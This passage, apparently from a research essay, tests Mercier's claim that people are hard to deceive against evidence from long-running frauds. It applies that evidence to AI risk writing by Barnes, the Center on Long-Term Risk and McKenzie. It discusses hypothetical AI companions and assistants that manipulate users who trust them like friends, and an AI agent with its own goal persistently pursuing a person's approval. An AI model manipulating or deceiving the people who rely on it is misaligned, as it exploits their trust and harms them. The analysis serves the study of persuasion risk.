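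Mercier made the evolutionary part of his case in an interview with Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He argued that if listening to others had harmed people on average, they would have evolved to stop listening. Chimpanzees have little reason to trust one another, and they usually ignore a person who points to help them find something. Humans can accept much more information because they check what they hear and who is telling them.

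Wiblin objected that this checking evolved among people who knew each other, whereas today strangers and marketing experts compete to influence us. He compared it to our taste for food, which evolved long before manufacturers began designing snacks. Mercier replied that even most overweight people miss their calorie target by only about 10%. He thinks people today reject true information more often than they accept false information.

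The fraud record partly supports Mercier. Most people seem to ignore a fraudster's first message, and stories about victims leave those people out. But fraud can be profitable even if almost everyone is careful. At 20 cents per false lead, the hypothetical fraud in the table would just break even if 9,999 people in 10,000 refused to pay. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* likewise accepts that others have exaggerated people's gullibility, but rejects Mercier's further claim that deception is therefore rare and unsuccessful. The evolutionary argument is also about averages, so a woman who gains from trusting her friends for 60 years can still lose her savings to one of them.

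In Scientific American's *In the Con We Trust*, the writer Maria Konnikova adds that people easily recognise a con when the target is someone else, but see an offer made to them as good fortune they deserve. Mercier could answer that most people still turn such offers down, and Konnikova's remark doesn't include a figure for how many accept.

The best reply to Mercier draws on his own view that we are mostly rational with friends, relatives and colleagues, and change our minds when we should. In a long fraud, the fraudster becomes a friend or colleague. Ruth tested the trading site with a small sum and listened to someone who had been kind to her for two months. Both were sensible, but Daniel had fabricated all the evidence she was judging. Unlike a flat-earther, she also acted on her belief, sending £40,000.

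Mercier's case therefore gives strong reason to doubt that an AI could talk anyone into anything in a few minutes, but much weaker reason to doubt that an AI could manipulate people who already treat it as a colleague.

### Writers on AI risk who could use this evidence

Barnes makes the same evolutionary argument in *Risks from AI persuasion*. She doubts that brief contact with someone we don't trust can easily change what we do in important ways. She thinks the main limit on persuasion is the supply of personal attention. Friends and partners probably influence people far more than propaganda does, but it has been impractical to supply every target with a friend. AI companions and assistants might remove that limit.

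She estimated the chance that each of three kinds of persuasive AI would be technically possible at least a year before AI that can make long-term strategic plans, given about $100 million of dedicated effort. She gave 30% each for a companion as influential as a charismatic partner and an assistant that people trust over their friends. She gave 15% for a system that wins a person's trust about half the time, even after a warning that it may be lying. She called the numbers "very made-up".

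Barnes compares AI with canvassers, spouses, cults and hypnotists but doesn't discuss fraud. Evidence from fraud would help answer one of her open questions, which is how much money someone can get from a person for a given amount of access to their time and attention. Norfleet's swindlers made $640 per day of work, which is a rough answer based on one successful fraud. A scam compound's financial records would give a better one.

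Fraud supports her claim that attention matters, because inexperienced compound workers win people's trust by writing to them every day. It also gives some support to her idea that AI could become persuasive before it can plan far ahead, since these workers only follow someone else's playbook. But senior staff take over for the final stage, so the compounds don't show that a persuader without a long-term plan could complete the fraud.

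Barnes worries most about governments and movements that use AI to fix the beliefs of whole populations. Fraud is a weaker precedent for this, because a fraudster can ignore people who resist, while a government would have to win over many of them.

*Persuasion Tools*, a self-described speculative piece from the Center on Long-Term Risk, begins with Wei Dai's worry about systems that could produce the most convincing argument for any conclusion and any audience. It then asks whether most people already treat arguments as a security risk and judge who is making them instead. Mercier would expect people to defend themselves this way. The defence works only if they can tell who is speaking, and frauds like the Arup video call succeed by faking the speaker's identity.

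McKenzie uses fraud to reason about criminals who use AI. He treats scams as businesses that have targets, training and suppliers, and that go wherever the returns are best. This works well for people who want money, and it explains why lower costs should bring elaborate cons to ordinary victims. It is less useful for predicting how an AI agent with its own aim would behave. A business gives up on a target who costs more than he is worth, but an agent that needs one approval and has plenty of cheap computing time may have no reason to stop.
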